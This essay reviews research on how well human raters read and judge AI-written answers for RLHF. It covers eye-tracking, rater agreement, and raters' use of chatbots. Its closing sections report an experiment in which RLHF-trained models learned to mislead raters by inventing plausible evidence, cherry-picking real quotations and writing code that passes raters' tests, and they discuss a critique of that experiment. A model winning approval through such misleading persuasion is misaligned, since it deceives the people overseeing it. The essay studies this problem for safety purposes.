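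The same caution applies to the planted errors. Nobody had asked the reviewers for a complete list of errors. Reviewers also have to judge a paper's importance and originality, and one who finds two fatal flaws may see no point in looking for a third. Raters are in a similar position when they have to cover accuracy, tone and usefulness in one verdict. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao et al., 2025) cites evidence that reviewers assess each criterion less well when they assess several at once.

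*FLAWS* tested only language models, so it doesn't update the figures for people. Xi and colleagues used language models to insert errors that undermine the central claims of machine-learning papers, producing 713 altered papers. The best model tested, GPT-5, included the inserted error among its top ten guesses for 39.1% of them.

### Specialists judging AI-written answers

Recchia and colleagues provide the best figures on how well people judge text written by a language model. They asked specialists whether AI-written answers, arguments and computer programs were sound. The table gives the share of flawed items that the specialists caught and the share of correct items that they accepted.

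| Material | Who judged it | Flawed items caught | Correct items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers to medical exam questions | one clinician | 44% | 92% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | one lawyer | 82% | 96% |
| Sentences in arguments about surgery | majority of three clinicians | 90% | 92% |
| Sentences in arguments about Lojban, an invented language | one expert speaker | 87% | 99% |
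| Solutions to programming problems | one programmer | 98% | 99% |

The clinicians accepted 56% of the flawed medical answers as correct, and these false positives made up most of their mistakes. Their overall accuracy was 57.7%. Rejecting all 222 answers without reading them would have scored 72%, because 160 were flawed.

A rough calculation shows how these rates could affect preference comparisons. Suppose a clinician sees one correct and one flawed answer to the same question and judges each separately. The clinician accepts the correct one and rejects the flawed one 41% of the time, and does the reverse 4 or 5% of the time. In the remaining 55% of cases, the clinician accepts both or rejects both, and has to choose between them on some other basis. If the clinician chooses at random in those cases, they prefer the correct answer in 68% of all comparisons. If they choose the more fluent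 answer, and the flawed one is always more fluent, they prefer the flawed answer in 59%. The same level of understanding could therefore produce noise or a bias, depending on how people choose when they can't tell which answer is better.

Recchia and colleagues chose the medical questions so that the model which wrote the answers, a version of GPT-4, was wrong on 80% of them. They also checked that the solution didn't appear on the first page of Google results. The clinicians who helped to establish the labels could use the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, but individual clinicians chose the official answer from five options only 51 to 59% of the time. Two clinicians working on the same question chose the same option 61% of the time. Most of the clinicians trained in the UK and the exam is American, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences in medical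 practice. The researchers set aside 97 of the original 319 questions because neither clinician had agreed with the official answer.

Partway through, the researchers told these clinicians that the model did badly on this set of questions. One clinician, who worked on every question, agreed with the model 69% of the time before the warning and 58% after it, while their agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. The clinician's medical knowledge had presumably not changed, so some of the earlier mistakes seem to have come from trusting the model too much. The other clinicians, taken together, showed no significant change, so the evidence is only suggestive, coming from one person.

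The programmers did far better, but they could check their verdicts in a way that clinicians judging a medical answer could not. The researchers asked them to support each verdict with examples of input that the program handled correctly or, if they thought it was broken, an input that made it fail. The lawyers and surgeons had to judge every sentence in turn, so they couldn't skip an awkward paragraph. Their scores also cover only sentences on which the original reviewers had agreed, which left out 36 of 204 sentences in a subset of the surgical material. The specialists did well where they could test a claim or had to consider each one separately, and badly where they judged a long, persuasive answer as a whole. Because the tasks differed in these ways, the table doesn't show that lawyers read better than clinicians.

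Rejecting a flawed answer is also easier than saying what is wrong with it. Recchia and colleagues found that clinicians named the same problem as the reference clinician in 34% of the flawed medical answers. Programmers had particular trouble with arguments that reached the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning. In most of those cases only one of the two programmers noticed any flaw, and their explanations matched 26% of the time. These figures probably understate how often people found a real flaw, because a language model judged whether explanations matched and one argument can contain several flaws. Still, readers seem less likely to catch bad reasoning when its conclusion is correct. If raters behave the same way, they will reward such answers, and the model will receive no signal that its reasoning was wrong.

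### Authors and expert panels

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists checking an AI system's answers about papers the scientists had written themselves. The scientists readily noticed wrong or incomplete answers. A structured list of 20 kinds of error then appeared to help them find errors they had overlooked, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations. The group was small and there was no comparison group working without the list, so the size of the improvement is unknown. But the scientists can't have misunderstood their own papers, and they still missed errors, so understanding a text well enough to tell whether a claim about it is right doesn't guarantee that a reader will stop to check the claim.

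Knowledge of the subject did help them notice problems. In an earlier phase of the same project, a domain expert and a model developer both saw that an answer about testing a microphone array was incomplete, but only the expert noticed that it also confused the order of the tests.

When no gold label exists, researchers often rely on inter-rater agreement, which can look much better than it is. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three specialists answered the same structured questions about each of 24 papers on a virus that may be linked to breast cancer. At least two of them gave the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice items, yet Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was only 0.34. At least two of three people will always agree when a question has two options, and they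 will agree 78% of the time by chance when it has three equally popular options.

The researchers thought alpha was misleading with so few raters per item, so they designed their own measures. By those measures, two AI models' answers were statistically indistinguishable from the specialists'. But when specialists disagree this much, matching them is weak evidence that an answer is correct, whether a model or a fourth specialist gave it.

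### Checking summaries of whole books

Reading a novel takes most of a working day, so Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, avoided paying for that time by hiring 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure. The team chose 26 books from the readers' lists, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024 so that the AI models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Five models summarised each book. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and a reader marked each claim as faithful to the book, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, quoting evidence where possible. The readers could search the full text of the book as they worked.

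Checking five summaries still took about 11 hours and cost $200 per book, or about five and a half minutes and $1.65 per claim. The total cost was $5,200. The average book was 121,000 tokens long, or roughly 90,000 words, which takes just under six hours to read at 260 words a minute. So the checking took nearly twice as long as reading the book, even for people who already knew the story. If they had also been paid to read the books, the cost would have risen by about half.

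In their comments, the readers explained why it took so long. One said they knew straight away whether a claim was true but struggled to find a passage that proved it, because the themes were implicit. Claims about the writing style could have required quoting the entire book. For half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed, readers had to infer the error from the story because the book didn't contradict the claim outright. The quotations often gave too little context for someone who hadn't read the book to judge a claim. The same problem could affect any method that shows a judge selected extracts instead of the full text.

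Because the readers knew the whole book, they could also see what the summaries had left out, which checking claims one by one would not have revealed. They reported important omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, the best model on this measure, and in 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the worst.

FABLES has no gold labels apart from the readers' own judgements, so it can't measure how accurate those judgements were. On two of the books, a second person who had read the book checked 115 claims and agreed with the original reader 91.3% of the time. Because most claims in the summaries were true, about 77% agreement would be expected by chance, given how often the two people used each label. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.62, well above the virus specialists' figure though not strictly comparable with it. Individual readers were also consistent: in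 a sample of five books, 46 claims in the last summary had the same meaning as one in the first, and the readers gave all 46 the same label both times. Careful readers of a long text can evidently give stable and mostly matching judgements, but they need several hours per book.

### How a rating job differs from a test

These results don't transfer directly to raters at work, partly because the people tested had unusually strong reasons to read. QuALITY's untimed workers earned $6.50 for a text, plus 50 cents for each question on which they matched both the majority's answer and its judgment of whether the question was clear. The bonuses averaged $8.13, more than the basic pay. A developer collecting preferences usually has no agreed answer on which to base such a bonus. FABLES selected people who had chosen to read the books in their own time.

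The form of the task also differs, which could make raters either better or worse than the tests suggest. Raters get no question pointing them to the part that matters, and peer reviewers who also had none missed two-thirds of major errors. But a preference comparison puts two responses side by side, so if one gives a dose of 5 milligrams and the other 50, raters can see what to look up. This doesn't help when both responses make the same mistake. The tests of error-finding here had people judge items separately, so they don't measure how much comparison helps.

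These readers were also not asked which of two correct answers they preferred, so the scores don't capture cases where raters understand both responses but prefer the less complete one.

Most importantly, the experimenters set the reading time or paid people to take as long as they needed. The raters behind a real dataset could be closer to QuALITY's timed or untimed scores, depending on how long they read the text when nobody makes them. Only records of raters at work can show how long that is.

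## How raters read on the job, and what their preference data show

To find out how much of a text raters read when they don't have to finish it, researchers have recreated the rating task and tracked where people look. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred all the text on the screen, so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The 300 raters were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research studies. Three raters judged each of 1,000 comparisons from the "helpful" part of a public dataset that Anthropic collected in 2022. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, records which words each rater uncovered, for how long and in what order.

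### Where raters stop and what they go back to

The texts in PreferRead were short, partly because the researchers left out the longest tenth of the original items. A prompt and its two responses averaged 356 words in total, which takes a minute and a half to read at 238 words a minute.

Raters still skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 words of the one they chose, when responses averaged between 130 and 142 words. The skipped words clustered near the ends, especially in rejected responses, and de Langis and colleagues conclude that people often make up their minds partway through. A stricter measure counts only words on which the mouse rested for at least 160 milliseconds, which was 55% of the words in responses and 59% of those in prompts. But even careful readers pass quickly over words like "a" and "the", so much of the remainder is ordinary reading.

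Stopping early is sensible if a response has clearly gone wrong by its second sentence. It is riskier when both responses start well, because a rater who stops early will miss any false claim or useful warning in the last paragraph.

In 54% of trials, the rater left a section and later came back to it for at least a second. In 38% of trials raters returned to the response they chose, in 26% to the prompt and in 25% to the rejected response. Among raters who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last, apparently to confirm the choice. This second look might catch a mistake in the response they preferred, but it won't reveal a merit they missed in the other one.

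Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315. Some comparisons are probably harder or closer than others, which would cause both the hesitation and the disagreement, so these differences don't show that slow reading makes ratings worse.

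Raters who agreed had covered 58% of the words in the text, compared with 57% for raters who disagreed. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm rating quality. But they measure quality here by agreement, and raters can agree because they skipped the same passage.

### What eye movements add

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded something closer to ordinary chatbot use. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdwork platform, picked a topic from Wikipedia, asked AI models at least three questions and rated the answers. Software used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. On average, workers paid most attention to the early part of a response, and they spent more of their time there when responses were longer.

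Workers differed widely in how they read, which the averages don't show. Some read steadily to the end, others read to a certain point and then went back, and some barely read the response at all. All of them had passed a screening in which the researchers removed 24 of the original 83 workers, after checking how much of the text each one had looked at and reading the summaries they wrote of their conversations.

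Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which of two responses a worker would prefer. Models given only the question and the responses were right about 55% of the time, regardless of size, and adding the mouse and gaze records raised this to 64%. The researchers had chosen topics that people would have heard of but not know well, and they note that the responses rarely contained errors such readers would notice. Preferences will be hard to predict from the text if raters can't tell which answer is more accurate, but also if raters understand everything and have varied tastes.

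Webcams are too imprecise to show which words somebody read, so Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory eye tracker for their *OASST-ETC Dataset*. Twenty-four people with master's degrees compared responses that averaged 58 words, and their eyes never settled on about half of the words. Even educated people reading very short texts in a laboratory skipped that much, so the 55% coverage in PreferRead is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

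The participants spent slightly longer per word on responses that the original raters had rejected. Weak writing may take longer to understand, or readers may pause on claims that look wrong. The rejected responses were also shorter. Since the labels came from other people, the result doesn't show how a reader's gaze relates to that reader's own choice.

Eye tracking can identify text that a rater never looked at, but it cannot distinguish a rater who misunderstood the text or lacked the knowledge to follow it from one who understood it and preferred the shorter summary. For example, if a rater comparing the two summaries of the drug trial looks for three seconds at the confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.21, that rater could be a statistician weighing the result or someone who has never heard of a confidence interval. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions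 about the later parts of responses, mainly to make them read to the end. The answers would also provide evidence of whether raters understood what they read.

Participants in the laboratory study could skip up to 15 of their 45 prompts if they lacked the background to judge them. According to Android Authority, people who review responses from Google's Gemini models were previously also told to skip tasks that needed expertise they didn't have, for example in coding or maths. Under a rule like that, raters who lack the knowledge to judge a response leave it unlabelled instead of labelling it wrongly, provided they realise what they don't know.

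### Checking claims against a source

None of these recordings gave raters a long document to check. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) came closer in *Real-World Summarization*. They hired 124 crowdworkers through Prolific to compare short AI-written hotel "highlights" with the descriptions they were based on, and to mark any words that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to verify. Each worker judged eight real highlights and two attention checks. One check described a Dubai hotel as having views across the Hudson River to New Jersey.

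Only 24% of the workers passed the checks, even though passing raised their pay from £8 an hour to £12.60. The most common problem was marking too much. The company's experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32, and false marks were more frequent with longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description assumed it wasn't there, despite instructions encouraging them to use the search function.

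Here, people rejected true claims because they failed to find the relevant passage, which is the opposite of the clinicians' mistake of accepting flawed medical answers. A reward model trained on such marks would learn to penalise accurate details that take effort to look up. The researchers concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks with longer inputs and potentially subjective judgements. That conclusion is broad for a single task, and marking exact words is more demanding than choosing between two texts. Still, the researchers had run three pilot studies and restricted the job to native speakers with good approval records.

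Time limits may make such searches less likely. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes a person who rated Gemini's responses for a contractor and told The Guardian that the timer for each task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15. In that time the rater had to read, fact-check and score about 500 words per response, sometimes more. Reading two such responses takes about four minutes at an average pace, which leaves 11 for the prompt and checking. The 4,000-word trial report alone would take 17 minutes to read. This is one person's account, and other projects may allow more time.

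### What agreement between raters can show

Most preference datasets contain no reading records, so researchers commonly judge their quality by how often raters agree. In Stiennon and colleagues' early RLHF work on Reddit summaries, individual raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. Yuntao Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowdworkers 63% of the time on the Anthropic dataset used in PreferRead, according to de Langis and colleagues. PreferRead's raters made the same choice as the original rater 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They also agreed little with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25).

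The tasks explain at least some of the difference. Raters can check a summary against the post it summarises. But one PreferRead prompt is a request for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties, and two people who read every word might well prefer different suggestions. The Anthropic dataset also has only one rater per comparison, so nobody can tell from the labels alone which choices were obvious and which were contested.

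Even where taste plays no part, an agreement rate doesn't reveal how often raters are right. Suppose one response is better, and two raters each identify it with probability a, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 63% then corresponds to an accuracy of either about 75% or about 25%, because raters who usually pick the worse response agree as often as raters who usually pick the better one. If raters tend to make the same mistakes, agreement can be high at any level of accuracy.

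In the hotel data, crowdworkers agreed slightly more on the longer descriptions, where more of their marks were false. Schmidtová and colleagues had two people mark each highlight and measured how far their marks overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.34 for hotels with longer descriptions and 0.28 for those with shorter ones. A researcher who looked only at agreement would have put more trust in the less accurate marks, although the difference is small and the two groups judged different hotels.

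### Assertive wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* tests whether real raters are swayed by confidence, like the hypothetical raters in the earlier calculation, who picked the more confident answer whenever they couldn't check. The researchers asked five AI models to summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do everyday tasks. Instructions hidden from the raters told the models to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they were experts. Other hidden instructions varied how complex the language was. Crowdworkers then looked for seven kinds of error in the responses. For comparison, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

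The errors that matter most here are factual errors, which are false statements about the world, and inconsistencies, which misrepresent something in the prompt, as when a summary changes what the article reported. The table gives the share of responses in which each group found one, excluding responses where the model refused to answer.

| Style of response | Factual error: crowdworkers | Factual error: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers |
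|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

If the researchers' checks are right, the crowdworkers caught at most about a fifth of the factual errors in ordinary responses and at most one in eleven in assertive ones. The crowdworkers marked cautious responses as containing a factual error three times as often as assertive ones, but the researchers found such errors half as often in cautious responses as in assertive ones. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false.

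The crowdworkers also missed most of the inconsistencies, even though everything they needed to spot a misrepresented article was on the screen. This suggests that a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, although finding a false statement about the world may take expertise or a web search.

Complex language had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded responses and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. The crowdworkers missed about four errors in five whether the wording was simple or complex.

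Lack of attention is probably not the main cause either. In an earlier experiment for the same paper, the researchers sometimes swapped one response for an answer to a different prompt. Crowdworkers scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, so they had read enough to notice an obvious mismatch. Checking facts takes longer, and the instructions told raters to use Google or Wikipedia. But raters earned £0.60 per pair, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater must have spent less than three minutes reading a prompt and two responses and looking for seven kinds of error in each.

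The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers' 300 examples cover five styles, or about 60 responses each, so their error rates are based on roughly 7 to 15 factual errors per style. They were also testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their judgements are not strictly unbiased. A few misjudged responses would change the exact ratios but could hardly explain the gap on assertive responses, where the researchers found about eleven times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers.

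A model can learn this kind of error. Raters gave higher overall quality scores to responses that seemed more assertive (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match). Some of this may be justified, since confidence is often warranted in a good answer. The researchers also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models that raters scored equally highly. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

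Asking raters to judge accuracy separately does not fully solve the problem. Raters marked a response as containing more factual errors when it belonged to a different prompt, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Their bad overall impression had evidently affected their view of the facts. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern over three rounds of evaluation. Evaluators often conflated criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency, and they relied more on fluency and form as the tasks became denser. The evaluation forms also changed between rounds, so denser tasks may not be the only reason for this shift.

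### Judging old comparisons again

Experiments with planted styles show what can go wrong, but they don't measure how many labels in a real dataset are wrong. To estimate that, in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three members of their laboratory rejudge 160 comparisons from the Anthropic dataset, half from the part about helpfulness and half from the part about avoiding harm. The original raters had to pick one of the two responses, but the new ones could also say that both were good or both were bad. The majority vote decided each comparison.

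In 25% of cases, the majority of the new judges preferred the response that the original rater had rejected, and in another 25% they thought both responses were bad. They therefore agreed with the original rater in at most half of all comparisons, and in at most two-thirds of those where they thought one response was better.

Some of the original labels look like plain mistakes. In one conversation, a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other recommendations. The original rater chose a response that enthused about board games and offered to design a new one. The rejected response suggested dancing, a walk on the beach and cooking together. The rater may have misread the question, clicked too quickly or liked the friendly tone, but the label doesn't show which.

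Yeh and colleagues used their judges' notes to sort the sources of unreliable labels into six types. The table shows how often each type occurred in two groups of comparisons.

| Source of unreliability | New judges disagreed | Both responses bad |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the original rater | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question or missing context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria, such as brevity or detail | 29% | 25% |
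| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 4% | 36% |

The 2% in the first row is not a reliable measure of misreading, because the table leaves out the quarter of comparisons in which the new judges preferred the rejected response. Those are where an original rater's mistake is most likely to show up. The first column covers cases on which three experienced people disagreed, and many of those are matters of taste.

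The second column shows a problem that better reading wouldn't fix. If both responses give advice on burglary, a rater who understands them perfectly still has to pick one, and the resulting label looks like any other preference. Letting raters answer "both are bad" would remove many of these arbitrary choices.

The new judges' majority vote can't be treated as the correct answer, because the judges all belonged to one research group, used their own sense of what was helpful or harmless, and agreed only moderately. Their Fleiss's kappa, which is like Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters, was 0.46. Most of the conversations in the published examples are also short and casual. The audit supports the view that a large share of these labels would change if other people judged them, but it doesn't show how many would change because the original rater had misunderstood something.

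### Raters who contradict themselves

Another way to look for bad labels is to check whether raters are consistent. Besides the repeated ratings in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar requests, with scores from 100 people. In three of the pairs, the two requests meant the same thing in different words. For these, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

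The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests. A developer's choice of whose ratings to keep can therefore change what a model learns to refuse, even if all the raters have read the same sentence.

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to a lack of settled opinions, as they did in PRISM, so the consistent raters weren't necessarily the ones who understood. They argue that inattention can't explain all of it, since the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Differences in demographics, ideology and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it in advance.

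Part of the pattern may come from the scale. A rater who scores every request at 95 or above will look perfectly consistent and very strict, while one who uses the whole scale has more room to vary. Removing raters who use the whole scale would raise the average without necessarily improving it. The researchers leave open whether filtering on consistency produces better reward models.

In the researchers' most striking example, one person gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a request that meant much the same but was worded as maximising power output. The researchers think the wording created this preference. But the rater may not have known what boron does in a reactor, and someone who doesn't could easily mistake the second request for an ordinary engineering question. Asking the rater what each request would do to the reactor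 would help show which explanation is right.

Consistent scores can also be wrong. Consistency checks, such as repeated questions, work well for finding raters who guess or whose judgments drift, but poorly for finding stable misconceptions. A rater who always takes a confidence interval that includes 1 as proof of a benefit will make the same mistake each time the question is repeated.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

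All of this assumes that raters judge the responses themselves. A rater can instead paste two long responses into a chatbot and ask which is better, and the label then reflects the chatbot's reading. Fast Company reported that Outlier, a platform that pays people to train AI models, has taken steps against workers who use chatbots to write responses that should come from a person.

Estimates of how often crowdworkers use language models vary with the task. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. The paper also cites earlier estimates that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models for writing tasks. Most of the researchers who noticed such answers had relied on a typical AI writing style or implausibly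 fast work. When a rater only chooses between two responses, there is no writing style to check, so only speed would remain as a clue.

The most direct evidence suggests much lower rates. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with the workers' records of 712,930 completed studies. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but they did so in only 1% of submissions. The rate did not detectably increase between December 2022 and February 2026. Five per cent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

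About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, so AI use isn't confined to writing. Researchers rarely caught it. They paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions visibly banning AI. Prolific's own detector covers only open-ended questions.

The 1% figure may not hold for RLHF raters. Sehgal and colleagues studied research tasks of all kinds on one platform. They could not see workers' use of other chatbots, which three-quarters of the workers also used more than once a month. But they studied only regular ChatGPT users, who may be more likely than other workers to ask for help. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies. Comparing two answers about a 4,000-word report is a long task and, if the developer pays for the reading, a well-paid one, so raters are probably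 more tempted to use a chatbot for it than workers are for the average survey.

A developer who wants human judgements as a check on AI models needs them to be independent of those models, even though a chatbot's verdict may be no worse than that of a tired rater who has skipped the report. If several raters paste the same comparison into the same chatbot, their answers will tend to match even if none of them has read the text, and the reward model will learn the chatbot's errors as human preferences.

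## Experiments that train models on raters' judgements

Reading records and old labels can show that raters miss things, but finding out whether a model learns their mistakes requires training one and checking the result. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Wen and colleagues trained small language models with RLHF, had people judge the output before and after training, and checked those judgements against gold labels. They expected approval to rise more than correctness, and people to accept more wrong answers than before training.

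### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

The reading task used QuALITY, the test built on long stories and articles. Each question was reduced to the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. A rater saw the question, both options, the argument and the whole passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. An average reader can read about a fifth of such a passage in that time, not counting the time needed to read the argument. In the programming task, a coding model of similar size wrote solutions to puzzles from the APPS collection. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on inputs of their choice.

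These raters were better than most. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a practice round. They dropped people who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, or up to $60 an hour. None of the raters knew which model had written the output they were judging. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so their mistakes were probably not due to lack of effort.

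The models were trained on three signals. A "general" reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users ask a question and vote for the better of two models' answers. A "task-specific" reward model learned from 8,525 ratings of arguments about QuALITY questions, which people in an earlier debate experiment had made without a time limit. There were too few ratings of programs to train on, so the researchers imitated a rater. In their pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each puzzle. This rule matched raters' verdicts nearly as well as raters matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The programming result therefore comes from training on a stand-in for raters' checks, without any actual ratings.

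### More approval without more correct answers

| Training signal | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

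Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on unstable training, gives the change as −1.8 points for the general reward model. The model became more convincing without becoming more accurate, as would be expected if the training signal contained a systematic error.

After training with the task-specific reward model, the arguments left raters worse off than guessing, since they were wrong 58.5% of the time and a coin toss would have been wrong 50% of the time. Both reading experiments began from the same model, so the gap between 40.8% and 42.9% gives a rough idea of how much these figures vary with the sample of questions. The false positive rates in the last column cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each experiment. A few gullible raters can't account for the increases, because between 71% and 90% of raters, depending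 on the experiment, made more mistakes after the model was trained than before.

The raters' written comments help explain what changed. Before training, the model often invented evidence, which was sometimes nonsensical, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it still invented evidence, but the statistics and quotations it made up were plausible, and it defended the same answer throughout. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which is harder to catch because a rater who checks the quotation will find it in the passage.

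Training had a similar effect on the programs. Incorrect programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters stopped trying to follow the code and relied on tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, against 58.3% for the starting model's, but only the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and still made more mistakes.

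As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. Correctness went up, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the original reward. On the reading task, the new reward gave no advantage to persuasive explanations, and raters often answered that they were unsure. These results support the view that the flawed reward taught the model to persuade. They don't show that the flaw came from raters' poor reading, and a later examination of the code suggests a more ordinary source.

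### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment but ended up disputing it. Their critique appeared online in December 2025 and then in the 2026 blog-post track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper a year earlier. They reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, using the original code, and again found that reward rose while accuracy fell on the automatic measures. But the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting model chose B for 88.5% of questions.

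They traced this to the models' inputs. The training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the cut stories with the full ones and classified about 86–88% of the cut versions as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward model scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, without any of the story. The original paper lists these inputs in an appendix but does not mention that the story is missing.

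So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it. The model could then learn only how to sound right. The control with true correctness doesn't rule this out, because a modest gain was still possible when some of the cut stories contained the answer and QuALITY's options carry clues. The cuts were milder in the programming task, where about a third of the puzzles lost part of their description. The model's programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read.

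Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, which meant switching to Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 can't process a text that long. They also had the model write out its reasoning before its answer. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, so the full story accounts for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts had removed part of the original effect.

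The corrected run covers only one of the three experiments. The researchers were short of computing time and did not rerun the experiments with the task-specific reward model or the programs. They also ran no new human study. The corrected model still gets 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has checked how persuasive its wrong answers are. A model can become more accurate overall while its remaining mistakes become harder to catch, which would matter more for real products than the failure of a model that never learned anything.

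The first author told the critics that the story was left out deliberately, because human judges in the earlier debate experiment hadn't seen it either. In a longer reply, the original authors argued that raters with little time cannot check a long article against every answer, so a reward model without the article is a fair imitation of them. They added that many developers also cut long inputs, and that they never asked the model, through prompts, examples or rewards, to deceive anyone. The critics pointed out that the judges in the debate experiment had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were real.

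The experiment provides little evidence of how strongly ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. The paper presented its training as a standard RLHF pipeline, but in a standard pipeline the reward model receives the prompt, including any attached document. Real raters who skim also catch some errors, while this reward model could catch none that required the story. The reply's case for a narrower claim is reasonable, because a reward model without access to the source does resemble a rater who never opens it, and the experiment shows what a model would learn from such a rater.

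### What the critique leaves standing

The critique concerns how the models were trained, so it doesn't apply to the raters' performance before RLHF. Selected, well-paid native speakers, with the passage on the screen, misjudged about 41% of the starting model's answers. There were only two options, so guessing would have got 50% wrong. The raters did about as well as people who find the answer to fewer than one question in five and guess the rest.

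Most of the 41% error rate probably reflects the time limit. QuALITY's untimed readers chose the gold label from four options 91% of the time, so people like these raters could answer the questions when given enough time. The model's arguments were also poor guides, because the model had usually not seen the relevant paragraph and so could not quote it to save raters a search. With a better model, the error rate might be lower than 41% when the model argues for the right answer and higher when it argues for a wrong one. The figure is best read as the error rate for raters given three minutes with a long text, not as a general estimate of how often raters are wrong.

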